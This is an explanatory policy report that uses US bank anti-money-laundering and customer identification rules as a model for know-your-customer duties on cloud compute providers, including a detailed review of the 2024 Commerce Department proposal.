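# Bank anti-money-laundering checks as a model for know-your-customer rules on computing power

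## Why banks check their customers, and why compute providers might

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require a business to establish who its customers are and what risk each of them poses. The most developed KYC rules are those for banks. In the United States, they are based on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, which Congress has amended many times. Their purpose is to stop criminals from passing their earnings through the financial system unnoticed. Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed, and more recently imposed, similar duties on compute providers, the firms that give others access to the computing power used to train and run AI systems. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) develops the idea in some detail, starting from the bank rules. How far those rules can serve as a model depends on why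 they work for banks, to the extent that they do.

Money laundering makes criminal proceeds look like lawful income. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes the BSA rules and receives the reports, describes three steps in its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. Placement puts the dirty cash into the financial system. Layering moves it, often by wire through many accounts, until the trail is hard to follow. Integration brings it back as money with an apparently innocent source. *The Cash Connection*, the October 1984 report of the President's Commission on Organized Crime, described a ring of La Cosa Nostra members who sold heroin through American pizza parlors, sent the cash through New York to Switzerland and on to Italy, and bought more heroin with it there. Investigators put the sum at $25 million or more in about two years.

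### Why governments deputize banks

A large drug business takes in so much cash that the money itself is hard to handle. Street dealers collect ten- and twenty-dollar bills, and the money travels up the chain in boxes, suitcases and small trucks, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *IRS Believes $10,000-Cash Bank Transactions Will Lead to Mobsters* (1985). Eventually somebody has to take it to a bank. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that criminals in general must keep hiding, moving and drawing on their money, so they look for weak spots in banks' defenses. The bank sees the transaction as it happens, including the amount and usually a name.

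Banks are also fewer and easier to find than criminals. They have licenses and street addresses, and government inspectors can visit them. Three federal agencies examined 6,727 financial institutions in 1985, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office. The commission complained that the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had too few agents to chase launderers. It is cheaper for the state to require banks to do some of the monitoring.

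Legal scholars call a firm in this position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but who might be able to prevent it. For banks and compute providers, the answer depends largely on two conditions. The firm must be able to see the misconduct, or signs of it, in the ordinary course of its business. It must also have a reason to act on what it sees, because the customer pays it and the government usually does not.

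The commission's case studies include two banks that had enough information to suspect money laundering but lacked a reason to act on it. Luis Pinto, who belonged to a cocaine ring, made cash deposits, often of nearly $300,000, at People's Liberty Bank of Covington, Kentucky. He also frequently withdrew $10,000 from each of several branches on the same day. The bank never told the police. At Great American Bank, officers and employees took a fee for handling large amounts of cash without filing the required reports, and three narcotics organizations moved more than $94 million through the bank in about sixteen months.

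Deputizing has drawbacks even where it works. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) accepts that turning large firms into enforcers helps agencies that are short of resources, but warns that a bad design creates broad authority that answers to nobody. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the BSA forces banks to act as law enforcement agents, has raised their costs and eroded constitutional rights, and has produced no net benefit. The Supreme Court took a milder view of the constitutional question in two decisions recounted in *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr* (Freis, 2012), a speech he gave as FinCEN's director. In 1974 the Court found the burden on banks reasonable. In 1976, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that customers have no Fourth Amendment right of privacy in records that their bank keeps. That decision was the main reason for the Right to Financial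 Privacy Act two years later, and the commission later blamed that act for keeping useful information from investigators.

### From a cash report to five duties

Congress passed the BSA after reports of people carrying bags of cash of doubtful origin into banks, and because it worried that Americans were hiding illegal activity behind other countries' bank secrecy laws (IRS manual, *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law*, 2025). The second concern explains why a law that opens bank records has "secrecy" in its name. The law originally required banks only to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people making them, and keep records.

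The Act had little effect in its first fifteen years. The Department of Justice (1983) admitted in a guide that it had "not been well understood or used". Between 1970 and 1985 the Treasury penalized seven institutions, for about $800,000 in all. A lawyer for large banks told the Los Angeles Times that the government had enforced the law "in only isolated cases". An IRS official disagreed and said that his agency had been enforcing it for twelve years, though by his own figures more than half of its roughly 700 criminal investigations dated from the last two.

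On February 7, 1985, First National Bank of Boston, the sixteenth largest bank in the country, pleaded guilty to a felony for willfully failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. The court fined it the maximum of $500,000, about 0.04 percent of the unreported sum. Bank officials said they had simply misread a five-year-old regulation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine*. Within days it also emerged that the bank had exempted two companies from cash reports that belonged to the Angiulo family, reputed leaders of a Boston crime ring, although no connection between the two matters had been proven.

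The government had begun to suspect Massachusetts banks when the Treasury compared the cash accumulating at regional Federal Reserve Banks with the reports that local banks had filed. In Massachusetts in 1982, the two did not match. Routine inspection was less effective. Treasury officials told GAO that examiners generally missed the serious violations.

The events that followed are the best evidence that banks had lacked a reason to act, though they are less tidy than the usual account. According to GAO, the monthly count of cash reports fell from 68,000 in January 1985 to 63,000 in February, then rose to 76,000 in March and 127,000 in April, and reached 255,000 in December. The count had doubled before the Treasury imposed its first civil penalties of the year in June, so the publicity around the plea seems to have been enough to start the rise. Shawmut Bank, the third largest in Boston,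 began to check its own books on the day of the plea and then admitted to $191.2 million in unreported transactions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2nd Bank in Boston Admits Currency Error*. By the end of the year the Treasury had opened reviews of 76 institutions, most of which had come forward on their own, and had imposed $5.1 million in penalties on eleven of them. In January 1986 it fined Bank of America $4.75 million for 17,000 violations, a record at the time according to the Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*.

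GAO did not test whether enforcement caused the rise. Reports had already been climbing, from 121,000 in 1979 to 535,000 in 1984 by the IRS's count, and a 1984 law had just made violations felonies instead of misdemeanors. Still, a fourfold jump that began within weeks of a famous conviction is hard to attribute to the earlier trend.

More reports did not immediately give investigators more to work with. The IRS had set up its Detroit data center to process about 60,000 forms a month. Its backlog grew from 196,000 forms in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986, and anyone who searched the government's database that month found no cash reports received after October 1985. The center cleared the backlog in May. When businesses report out of fear, they file a lot of reports, and the government needs enough capacity to process them.

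Launderers adapted too, sending each runner to twenty bank branches a day with $9,000 for each branch, so six runners could place more than a million dollars a day without triggering a report. Splitting activity to keep each piece below a reporting threshold is called structuring. Appeals courts disagreed over whether it was illegal until Congress banned it in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which also made money laundering itself a federal crime. (Freis dates the ban on structuring to 1986, but Egan and Heim date it to 2001.) Before the act, as the President's Commission on Organized Crime had pointed out, prosecutors could not charge a launderer who complied with the reporting rules unless they could prove another federal offense.

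Banks already had to file a form when a transaction reached a fixed sum. In 1992 Congress added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which requires banks to use judgment as well. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, passed after the September 11 attacks, strengthened customer identification and extended anti-money-laundering programs to every kind of financial institution. It also ordered regulators to consider a bank's record on laundering when the bank applies to merge, and a blocked merger can cost a bank far more than the Boston fine did. The latest large revision, the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, provided for a federal register of companies' owners, among other things.

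A US bank now has five main duties. It must identify each new customer under a written customer identification program (CIP). If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It must compare account activity over time with what it knows about the customer's business and risk. This monitoring and the ownership check together make up customer due diligence (CDD). When the bank suspects crime, it must confidentially file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). It must also let government examiners inspect its compliance program regularly.

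### Computing power for rent

Compute is the processing power behind an AI system, and by extension the hardware that supplies it. Developers need compute for training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model over a huge number of examples until the model performs well, and for inference, in which the finished model responds to users. Engineers measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. FLOP per second is a different measure, the speed of a chip. According to figures that Egan and Heim cite, training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010.

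Some developers buy chips and build their own data centers, but many others rent computing power from cloud companies. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, names Google, Amazon and Microsoft among them. This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider keeps the machines, and the customer runs its own software on them over the internet. Export-control lawyers use the term "remote access" for using chips in someone else's data center without taking possession of them.

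Providers bill by the chip-hour, which can be converted into operations. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. Ten thousand such chips running for ninety days use 21.6 million chip-hours and perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The true figure would be lower, because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. A provider can therefore tell from its invoices roughly which customers have rented enough computing power to train a leading model.

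Compute providers therefore look like the same sort of checkpoint as banks. The machines are too expensive for most developers to own, and only a few firms rent them out on the largest scale; Egan and Heim add Oracle and Nvidia to the three above. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually pass through a sales team, so the provider deals with the customer before the chips start to run.

Compute providers are less like banks in what they can see of their customers' activity. A bank sees the payment that a launderer wants to disguise. A compute provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but its privacy promises, and sometimes encryption designed for the purpose, keep it from seeing what the customer computed. A developer that owns its data centers has no outside provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep records on their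 own internal use, but those companies would then be monitoring themselves.

### Three aims under one name

Microsoft, one of the largest providers, called for KYC in this field in its 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, and Egan and Heim published their scheme that October. A 2021 presidential order had already directed the Commerce Department to make IaaS providers verify and record who opens an account, and the department's 2024 proposal for identifying cloud customers built on that order. The order targeted hackers rather than AI. Proposals for compute KYC have mixed at least three aims ever since.

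Export control is one reason for compute providers to check their customers. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese firm could still use the same chips through the cloud. The offense would depend on who the customer is, so a check on identity and ownership addresses it directly. Egan and Heim preferred such checks to a blanket ban, partly because a provider can cut off rented access at any time, while nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country. The rule that the US issued in November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips is part of this line of policy.

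Identification rules meant to curb cyber abuse have to cover everyone who opens an account. Someone launching attacks from a rented server needs very little computing power, so any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would miss him. Even with universal checks, a verified name mostly helps investigators after the abuse, because it doesn't show what the account holder will do.

The remaining aim is safety oversight of frontier models, the most capable ones, which might help people build biological weapons or act in harmful ways that nobody expected. A government that knows who is training these models can question the developers and test the models. Most of the developers are already publicly known, and training a large model is not a crime. A provider reports such a customer because of how much computing power it uses, not because it suspects wrongdoing. The closest parallel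 in banking is the early BSA, under which banks reported large cash transactions for years before money laundering became a crime.

How much a provider can detect therefore depends on the aim of the checks. It can judge the scale of a training run well, but it is poorly placed to spot an attack from a small rented server. For export control, it must be able to identify who is behind a shell company. In all these cases the provider has a financial reason not to act, because any firm wants to keep a customer who spends tens of millions of dollars. When Egan and Heim wrote, no US rule required cloud companies to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips. Citing the years before the Boston case as a warning, they urged regulators to show that they would impose penalties large enough to matter.

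## How a bank identifies a new customer

The USA PATRIOT Act required a detailed rule on how US banks identify customers, and the Treasury and the bank regulators issued it in 2003. Banks had to apply it to all accounts from October 1 of that year, according to the FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act Examination Procedures for Customer Identification Programs*. Each bank writes its own customer identification program (CIP) to suit its size and business, but every program must meet the same minimum requirements. The rule's current text is in the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*.

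A bank's duty to identify a customer begins when somebody opens an account, which means a formal relationship such as a deposit, a loan or a safe-deposit box. A person who only cashes a check or sends a single wire is not a customer for this purpose. FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a chapter of the manual that bank examiners use, also excludes government bodies, most regulated financial institutions and certain publicly traded companies. A compute rule that copied the exemption for publicly traded companies would miss those that train AI models on rented chips. Regulators also could not simply extend the bank rule to computing, because FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* advises that processing or storing data for someone does not by itself create an account, even when a bank does it.

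### Four items and a reasonable belief

Before opening an account for a person, a US bank must have their name, date of birth, address and identification number. The address must describe a place where the customer can be found, so a rural mailbox number is acceptable but an ordinary post office box is not. A customer who has no address of their own can give a relative's. An American's identification number is their taxpayer number, which for most people is the Social Security number. A foreigner may instead give the number of a passport, or of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard.

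The bank needs these items before it opens the account, but it may verify them within "a reasonable time" afterward. It can use documents, other methods, or both. If Marsh went to a branch, an employee would probably ask for her driver's license or passport. Regulators encourage banks to check more than one document because counterfeits are easy to obtain. Since she is applying on her phone, the bank is more likely to compare her details with credit bureau or public database records. It could also contact her, ask another bank for a reference, or obtain a financial statement. A bank that uses these other methods must plan for cases such as customers who have no photo identification or never appear in person.

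These steps must give the bank "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The rule doesn't express that belief as a probability or require the bank to prove every item correct. If Marsh moved last month and the credit bureau still has her old address, the bank can accept her based on the other details. Checks on low-risk customers can be quite light. When a bank opens savings accounts for children at an elementary school, for example, FinCEN's guidance lets a teacher confirm who each child is. Riskier accounts call for more checking. According to the FFIEC, examiners may not treat minor lapses alone as proof that a bank's program is inadequate.

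A flexible standard spares banks a lot of pointless work, but it is harder than a checklist to apply in another industry. Compute providers would start without the two decades of guidance and inspections that banks have had to learn what counts as reasonable.

### A small company

Suppose two friends of Marsh's set up Northfield Software and want a business account. The customer is the company, so the bank collects its name, place of business and employer identification number. If the tax authorities have not issued the number yet, the bank can confirm that the company has applied for one, open the account, and obtain the number later.

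To verify the company, the bank may look at certified articles of incorporation, a business license or a partnership agreement. These papers show that Northfield legally exists, but not that it writes software, and they may contain little about who runs it. Under the CIP rule, the bank has to look at the people with authority over the account, such as those who can sign for it, only when it cannot verify the company in any other way. FinCEN's guidance gives the example of a partnership that has no papers proving its identity. For a trust, the bank verifies the trust itself and generally does not verify the beneficiaries.

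Banks must also identify a company's beneficial owners, which fills part of this gap. Without this separate requirement, a shell company with valid documents would pass as easily as Northfield does.

### When verification fails, and what stays on file

A bank's written procedures should cover cases where it cannot form a reasonable belief about who a customer is. They should set out when to refuse an account, what the customer may do with an account while checks continue, when to close it, and when to file a suspicious activity report. The rule leaves these decisions to the bank. If Marsh's Social Security number turned out to belong to a dead man, her bank might block outgoing transfers and ask for her passport. If she sent nothing, it might close the account and report her.

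A bank must keep the identifying information from account opening until five years after the account closes. For most accounts, it must keep its notes on how it verified the customer, and how it resolved any discrepancy, for only five years after making them. If Marsh keeps her account for twenty years, the bank will hold her original name, address and number for twenty-five years, but it may discard its verification notes from the account's opening after five. It doesn't have to photocopy her license, because a description with the document's type, number, place of issue and dates is enough.

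The rule also requires banks to check customers against any federal list of terrorists that the Treasury designates for the purpose. The Treasury had not designated a list as of January 2004, according to FinCEN's guidance. Banks did have to check the sanctions lists of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, another part of the Treasury, but under different regulations. A compute rule modeled on the CIP rule alone could therefore omit the sanctions check, which many people assume the CIP rule includes.

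### Relying on somebody else's check

If Northfield already has an account at another bank, its new bank may rely on the identification work done there when doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. The other bank must be federally regulated and have its own anti-money-laundering program. It must also sign a contract to perform the agreed steps and certify every year that its program is in place. A bank can instead use an agent, such as a car dealer who arranges loans, but then the bank is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

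Under the conditions banks must meet to rely on each other's identity checks, a working bank card would not be enough to prove a cloud customer's identity. The cardholder has presumably passed the issuing bank's check, but a cloud company that accepts the card ordinarily has no contract with that bank about identity checks, and the person typing in the number may have stolen it.

### What a passed check establishes

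If the caller were a thief who had bought Marsh's details after a data breach, all four items would still match the credit bureau's records, because they are hers. The comparison shows that the details belong together, but not that the caller is Marsh.

FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity*, an analysis of reports that financial institutions filed in 2021, distinguishes validation from verification. In validation, the bank checks whether an identity exists, whether only one person claims it and whether the evidence for it is authentic. In verification, the bank checks whether the identity belongs to the person presenting it, for example by matching a live video to the photograph on a license. The CIP rule uses "verification" more broadly and does not specifically require such a match.

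A criminal can also invent a person by combining real and false details, such as a genuine Social Security number and a made-up name. The bank may find enough real information in this synthetic identity to accept it. An even simpler method is to pay a real person. If Marsh opens the account herself and then lets a launderer use it for a fee, the launderer gets the use of an account even though her documents are genuine and the bank has identified her correctly.

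Hired account holders can pass any identity check, however good the technology, because they are who they say they are. Knowing a customer's true name makes it harder for someone the bank has thrown out to come back, but it is not evidence of honest intent. The agencies' guidance warns that a CIP alone will not meet a bank's other duties, including reporting suspicious activity. A compute provider would have the same problem with a real company that rents chips on behalf of a buyer who could not legally use them.

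### How often identity checks fail

FinCEN's staff analyzed about 3.8 million reports from 2021, combining automated searches with manual review of the checkboxes and written descriptions. They classified 1.6 million, or 42 percent, as related to identity. Those reports described $212 billion in suspicious activity.

The staff counted each report once under every type of activity it mentioned, for a total of about 2.4 million entries. General fraud accounted for roughly 1.2 million, false records for 423,000, identity theft for 222,000, and money laundering through third parties, which includes the use of straw men, for 154,000. Synthetic identities were not among the five most common types, so they appeared in fewer than about 110,000 reports. The reports probably undercount them, since an invented person cannot alert the bank to the fraud.

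The 42 percent is a share of suspicious reports. The analysis does not compare it with the number of accounts that banks opened, so it is not a failure rate for identity checks. Many of the reports concern forged checks, romance scams or hacked accounts, where the account holder may have properly passed the identity check years before. Others describe attempts that the bank stopped. The dollar total includes unpaid transactions and some double counting, although FinCEN left out amounts above $100 million to limit the effect of errors. The data also exclude impostors whom nobody noticed.

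About 323,000 entries, or 13 percent, mainly involved people who evaded or exploited weak verification. This category is more relevant, but it still mixes hired account holders with customers who refused to show identification. The figures show that financial institutions constantly encounter identity abuse, but they don't measure what fraction of impostors a CIP catches. To measure that, someone would have to send test applicants with false papers to a sample of banks, or trace a random sample of accounts back to their real users.

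The analysis is also too old to measure the effect of AI-made documents, because the 2021 reports predate the image generators that reached the public in 2022. FinCEN warned that advances in AI might make it easier, faster and cheaper to exploit identity checks, but gave no figure. AI-made documents have probably weakened remote checks most, because a bank that sees only a picture of a license cannot feel the card or hold it up to the light.

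### Looser on tax numbers, perhaps stricter on foreign cards

Social Security numbers have leaked so widely that many customers hesitate to type them into a website, and a thief may already know them. On June 27, 2025, three regulators of banks and credit unions, the OCC, FDIC and NCUA (2025), responded by allowing banks to obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party. Credit card issuers had been allowed to do this since 2003, and the order extended the permission to all accounts. Marsh could now give her bank the last four digits, and the bank could get the rest from a credit bureau. The bank must still have the full number before it opens the account, and every other part of the CIP rule still applies. Banks don't have to use the option, and the regulators can withdraw it if a bank cannot show that it knows its customers. On July 24, the Federal Reserve's board approved the same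 exemption for the banks it supervises (Reg Report, *Fed joins others in allowing banks to use third parties*, 2025).

Opponents had objected that small banks might struggle to pay for the lookup services, and one bank trade association doubted that the vendors had built them to prevent fraud. Others said that four digits reveal little. There are only 10,000 possible endings, so in a group of 119 people the odds are about even that two share one. The regulators replied that the bank would still hold all nine digits, which answers the worry about mixing up customers. Members of a state bank association had also said that four digits are easier to guess than nine. The regulators' reply is a weaker answer to this objection, because the credit bureau would supply the other five digits after a correct guess.

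The regulators relied mainly on experience with credit cards. FinCEN had analyzed suspicious activity reports and found no added risk from the way banks collected tax numbers, although the order gives no figures for this. Such reports also might not reveal such a risk, since a bank writes one to describe a suspected crime and may not mention where it got the customer's tax number. The order acknowledges that people who commit check fraud have often opened accounts online with false or stolen identification, which could be a reason to collect more from customers. But because thieves can buy tax numbers, asking for one was never a strong check, and the change probably weakens security less than it seems to.

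In May 2026, however, the White House's executive order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* gave the Treasury and the financial regulators 180 days to consider stricter CIP rules. It singled out the risks of foreign consular identification cards, which consulates issue to their citizens abroad. The existing rules neither require banks to ask about citizenship nor forbid accounts for noncitizens, according to Tokar's *Trump order would push banks to check clients' citizenship status*. FinCEN's proposal of November 17, 2026 covers only the identification of companies' beneficial owners, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), so it would leave the CIP rule unchanged.

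## The 2024 US proposal for cloud customer identification

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed that cloud companies run customer identification programs much like those of banks (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared these programs to the ones banks have had for many years, and Steptoe, in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, called the two similar "in many respects". The biggest difference is that a bank must identify nearly all its customers, while the proposal would require cloud companies to verify only foreign ones. Most of the proposal's practical difficulties come from this limit to foreign customers.

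### From hackers to AI models

The proposal began as a measure against hackers. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump (2021) issued Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which directed Commerce to write customer identification rules for American cloud (IaaS) providers. According to the order, foreign hackers rent American servers, carry out an attack, and then move to other servers and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain records through the courts. Resellers abroad make this easier because they may not know who their customers are. Trump's national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, described the order as closing a longstanding security loophole.

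The Commerce Department's 180-day deadline to propose rules passed in July 2021. That September it asked for public comment instead, and received 21 responses. The proposal followed President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which added two duties for cloud companies. They would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models, and make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities.

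In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden presented his order as a further step under the same national emergency over cyberattacks that Trump had relied on. This probably explains why the models that providers would report have an awkward official name ending in "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

### The proposal beside the bank rule

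| | Bank customer identification program | 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Banks, for nearly everyone who opens an account | US providers and US resellers, for foreign customers and customers with foreign beneficial owners |
| Data collected | Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Name, address, places of use, payment source, email, phone, internet (IP) addresses and times of access |
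| Verification | Documents or other methods, within a reasonable time after opening | Documents or other methods, before opening |
| Beneficial owners | A separate rule covers them | Same checks as for the customer, for anyone with a 25 percent stake or substantial control |
| Resellers | No equivalent duty | Foreign resellers must run their own programs, and providers must drop those that do not fix failures |
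| Records | Identifying data until five years after closing; verification notes for five years after the bank makes them | At least two years after the account closes or somebody last uses it |
| Yearly certification | None to the government | Required, for the provider and each foreign reseller |
| Exemptions | Regulators may exempt banks or types of account | Commerce may exempt providers that have an abuse-deterrence program |
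| Maximum penalties | Civil: $25,000, or up to $100,000 for larger transactions, per willful violation, before inflation adjustments. Criminal: five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases | Civil: $250,000 before inflation adjustments, or twice the transaction if that is more. Criminal: $1 million and twenty years in prison |

The cloud proposal borrows the bank rule's "reasonable belief" standard but would require providers to collect less personal data than banks do. The 2021 order listed a national identification number among the records to keep, but Commerce left it out, judging it too burdensome and unnecessary for verification. Commerce did not ask for a date of birth either. Without these details, a provider would find it harder to distinguish two people with the same name or to check an applicant against a credit bureau's files.

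The payment and connection records partly make up for this. A hacker who opened ten accounts under ten names might still pay for them all from one cryptocurrency wallet or manage them from one IP address. Such records help investigators link accounts after an attack, and helping law enforcement obtain records is one of the proposal's stated purposes.

The proposal still had drafting problems. Before an account opens, the provider must obtain the IP addresses used to access it and the time of each access, although no one could have accessed it yet. The provider must complete verification before opening the account, but it must also set terms for customers who use an account while checks continue. Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow this early access, so it may not have decided.

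The proposal closes one of two relevant gaps in the bank rule. It omits the exemption for certain publicly traded companies, so a publicly traded foreign AI developer would have to pass the checks. The other gap remains because the proposed identification rule does not require providers to check customers against government lists of known malicious actors, although Commerce's cost analysis assumes they would.

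Every year, a provider would certify that its program complied with the rule and had kept up with new threats. The certification would include the number of customers, the tools for detecting cyberattacks and large training runs, and a list of foreign resellers. For each foreign account still unverified, the provider would give the opening date, its plan for completing the check, and the date it would cut off access if the check failed. Commerce could also require the provider to submit its written program within ten days, assess its compliance, or request an audit. Banks undergo routine inspections instead of filing this paperwork.

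American resellers would count as providers, though they could adopt the customer identification program of the company whose service they sold. A foreign reseller would need a program that met the same minimum requirements. If a provider learned that a foreign reseller had not fixed its failures to meet them, the provider would have to end the relationship within thirty days. The duty would fall on the American company because Commerce can penalize it more easily than a small reseller abroad.

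A provider could gain an exemption from the identification rules by adopting an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. It would list warning signs, watch for them and respond, for example by suspending an account. Its board or senior management would have to approve the program. Commerce would also consider whether the provider joined an industry group for sharing threat data and cooperated voluntarily with investigators. The exemption would not cover the duty to report AI training, and Commerce could revoke it at any time.

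The bank rule does not let a bank replace identification with monitoring in this way. The substitution may be sensible for small rented servers, because monitoring a customer's behavior can reveal attacks that a name usually wouldn't. It works poorly for export control, because a Chinese company training an ordinary model on rented chips might not trigger any warning about hacking.

The penalties could also be heavier than those for banks. A provider that broke the rules on a $50 million rental could face a civil penalty of up to $100 million, whereas First National Bank of Boston's fine was a tiny fraction of the cash it had failed to report. But a missing certification may not involve a transaction, in which case the maximum would be $250,000 adjusted for inflation, a very small sum for a large cloud company.

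### Checking everyone to find the foreigners

Suppose Northfield Software, the two-person company from the bank example, wants to rent a server. The provider must first decide whether the proposal covers Northfield. Northfield is an American company, but the provider must also find out whether all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons", which includes citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States. An owner who is an Indian student in Ohio counts as a US person while she is there, but becomes a foreign person if she moves back to India and is not a permanent resident.

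In the notice's preamble, Commerce writes that providers would not have to verify the identity of American customers. But the rule text would require a provider to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. Another clause would exempt an account from the rules if the provider has verified, through documents or other methods, that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. In practice, a careful provider would verify American customers too, to confirm that they are exempt.

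A lighter check for people who claim to be American would be easy to exploit. Foreign hackers could avoid the other requirements by convincing the provider that they are American. They could use the billing address from a stolen American card and pay for a service that makes their connection appear to come from the United States. None of the items on Commerce's list proves nationality or residence. Commerce seems to have recognized this, since it asked whether the data would let providers tell foreign customers from others and what else they might need.

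Ownership can also change after the provider has classified an account as American. The preamble says that verification becomes necessary when an American customer adds a foreign beneficial owner. But the clause requiring customers to report new owners is among the rules that stop applying after that classification. If Northfield's owners sold half the company to a foreign investor, the provider might never find out.

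Banks avoid this problem by identifying everyone. Commenters in 2021 generally supported verifying all prospective cloud customers, but Commerce had limited authority to require it. Trump's order directed it to write rules about foreign persons, and the underlying statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), gives the president powers over transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A rule that explicitly covered all customers would probably need a new law from Congress.

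A company renting ten thousand chips negotiates a contract, so the provider can ask the company's lawyers where it is based and who owns it. Providers will have the most trouble telling whether the rule covers small, automated accounts, where a customer may supply only an email address and a card number. These are also the accounts a hacker would want. Commerce's cost estimate assumes that each provider will have only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year that are subject to the rule, which seems to leave out the work of checking whether the rule covers everyone else.

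### Closing accounts by person or by country

The proposal also gives Commerce a power that is not in the bank identification rule. Commerce could order American providers to refuse, close or restrict accounts under two "special measures", as Trump's order calls them. One targets a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of supplying them to attackers. The other targets a country where a "significant number" of people do so, and it could apply to any foreign person located there. The proposal does not define a significant number.

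This part of the proposal is modeled on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury act against a foreign country or bank "of primary money laundering concern". Commerce's draft adapts that wording in a heading about people and places "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern". Four of section 311's five measures require American financial institutions to collect or report information, for example about transactions or beneficial owners. The fifth prohibits or restricts the accounts that foreign banks hold with American ones. Commerce's draft has an equivalent only of the fifth, although Commerce could attach conditions to an account instead of closing it.

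Section 311 puts pressure on banks because they depend on access to dollars and the trust of their depositors. In 2005 the Treasury proposed to act against Banco Delta Asia, a Macau bank with North Korean customers, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money long before any final rule. The cloud power might put similar pressure on a large reseller, which needs its supplier and its reputation, but not on a hacker with a false identity, who would open another account.

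A country-wide ban would be harder to evade but would affect many innocent customers. Before choosing a measure, Commerce would have to consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' competitiveness. Each measure would expire after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure takes effect. One clause imposes it as soon as Commerce announces its decision, while another gives providers at least 180 days before they must act. The preamble mentions thirty days. Trump's order also has a 180-day delay, but it runs only once, from the date of the final identification rules. If the proposal's delay applied to every decision, a measure would bind providers for only the last 185 days of its first year. Half a year's notice would make the measure nearly useless against hackers who, according to Commerce, move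 quickly between servers.

### Reporting large training runs

A provider would have fifteen days to report to Commerce once it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such a transaction, so a provider could not escape the duty to report by avoiding the facts. A foreign reseller would have the same fifteen days to report to its provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within thirty days of the transaction.

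The report would identify the customer and its beneficial owners, and give the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, and the main type of AI chip. It would also describe how the customer protects the trained model from theft and list any serious security breaches in the past four years. A provider can calculate the number of operations from its own records, but it would have to ask the customer for most of the security details. The proposal doesn't specify what happens if the customer refuses to answer.

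Commerce gives examples of transactions that must be reported. An American cloud company must report if it invests in a foreign developer, pays partly in computing credits and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a covered model. An ordinary training contract can also become reportable partway through, if new results suggest that the model will be more capable than planned. When an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, the company must report, not the building's owner.

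The proposal leaves the threshold to later interpretive rules. Biden's order had set a temporary one with two main conditions: more than 10²⁶ operations, and training on machines in a single data center with a combined top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second have a combined top speed of 10¹⁹, so they would not meet the speed condition, even though at full speed they would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 116 days. A hundred thousand such chips would meet the speed condition and could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. A foreign developer could therefore have stayed under the threshold by using a smaller cluster for longer.

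Leaving the number out of the regulation would let Commerce close such gaps quickly. It also meant that companies commenting on the proposal couldn't know which customers they would have to report. The definition of training added to the uncertainty because it covered any process by which a model learns from data. A short adjustment to an existing large model might count, even if it used a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train the original.

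### Objections and the replies in the rule

In 2021, commenters disagreed about the scope of the rules. Some wanted Commerce to define providers as broadly as possible to catch more attacks. Others feared that a broad definition would cover companies that sell finished software or programming tools over the internet. The proposed definition partly addresses the second concern by covering services on which customers can run software they choose. But in the preamble, Commerce extends it to services that speed up websites, relay traffic or look up internet addresses, many of which don't let customers run anything. It excludes firms that only register domain names. Commerce was also unsure how many companies the rules would affect, and estimated between 25 and 1,837, depending on how many telecommunications resellers also resell cloud services.

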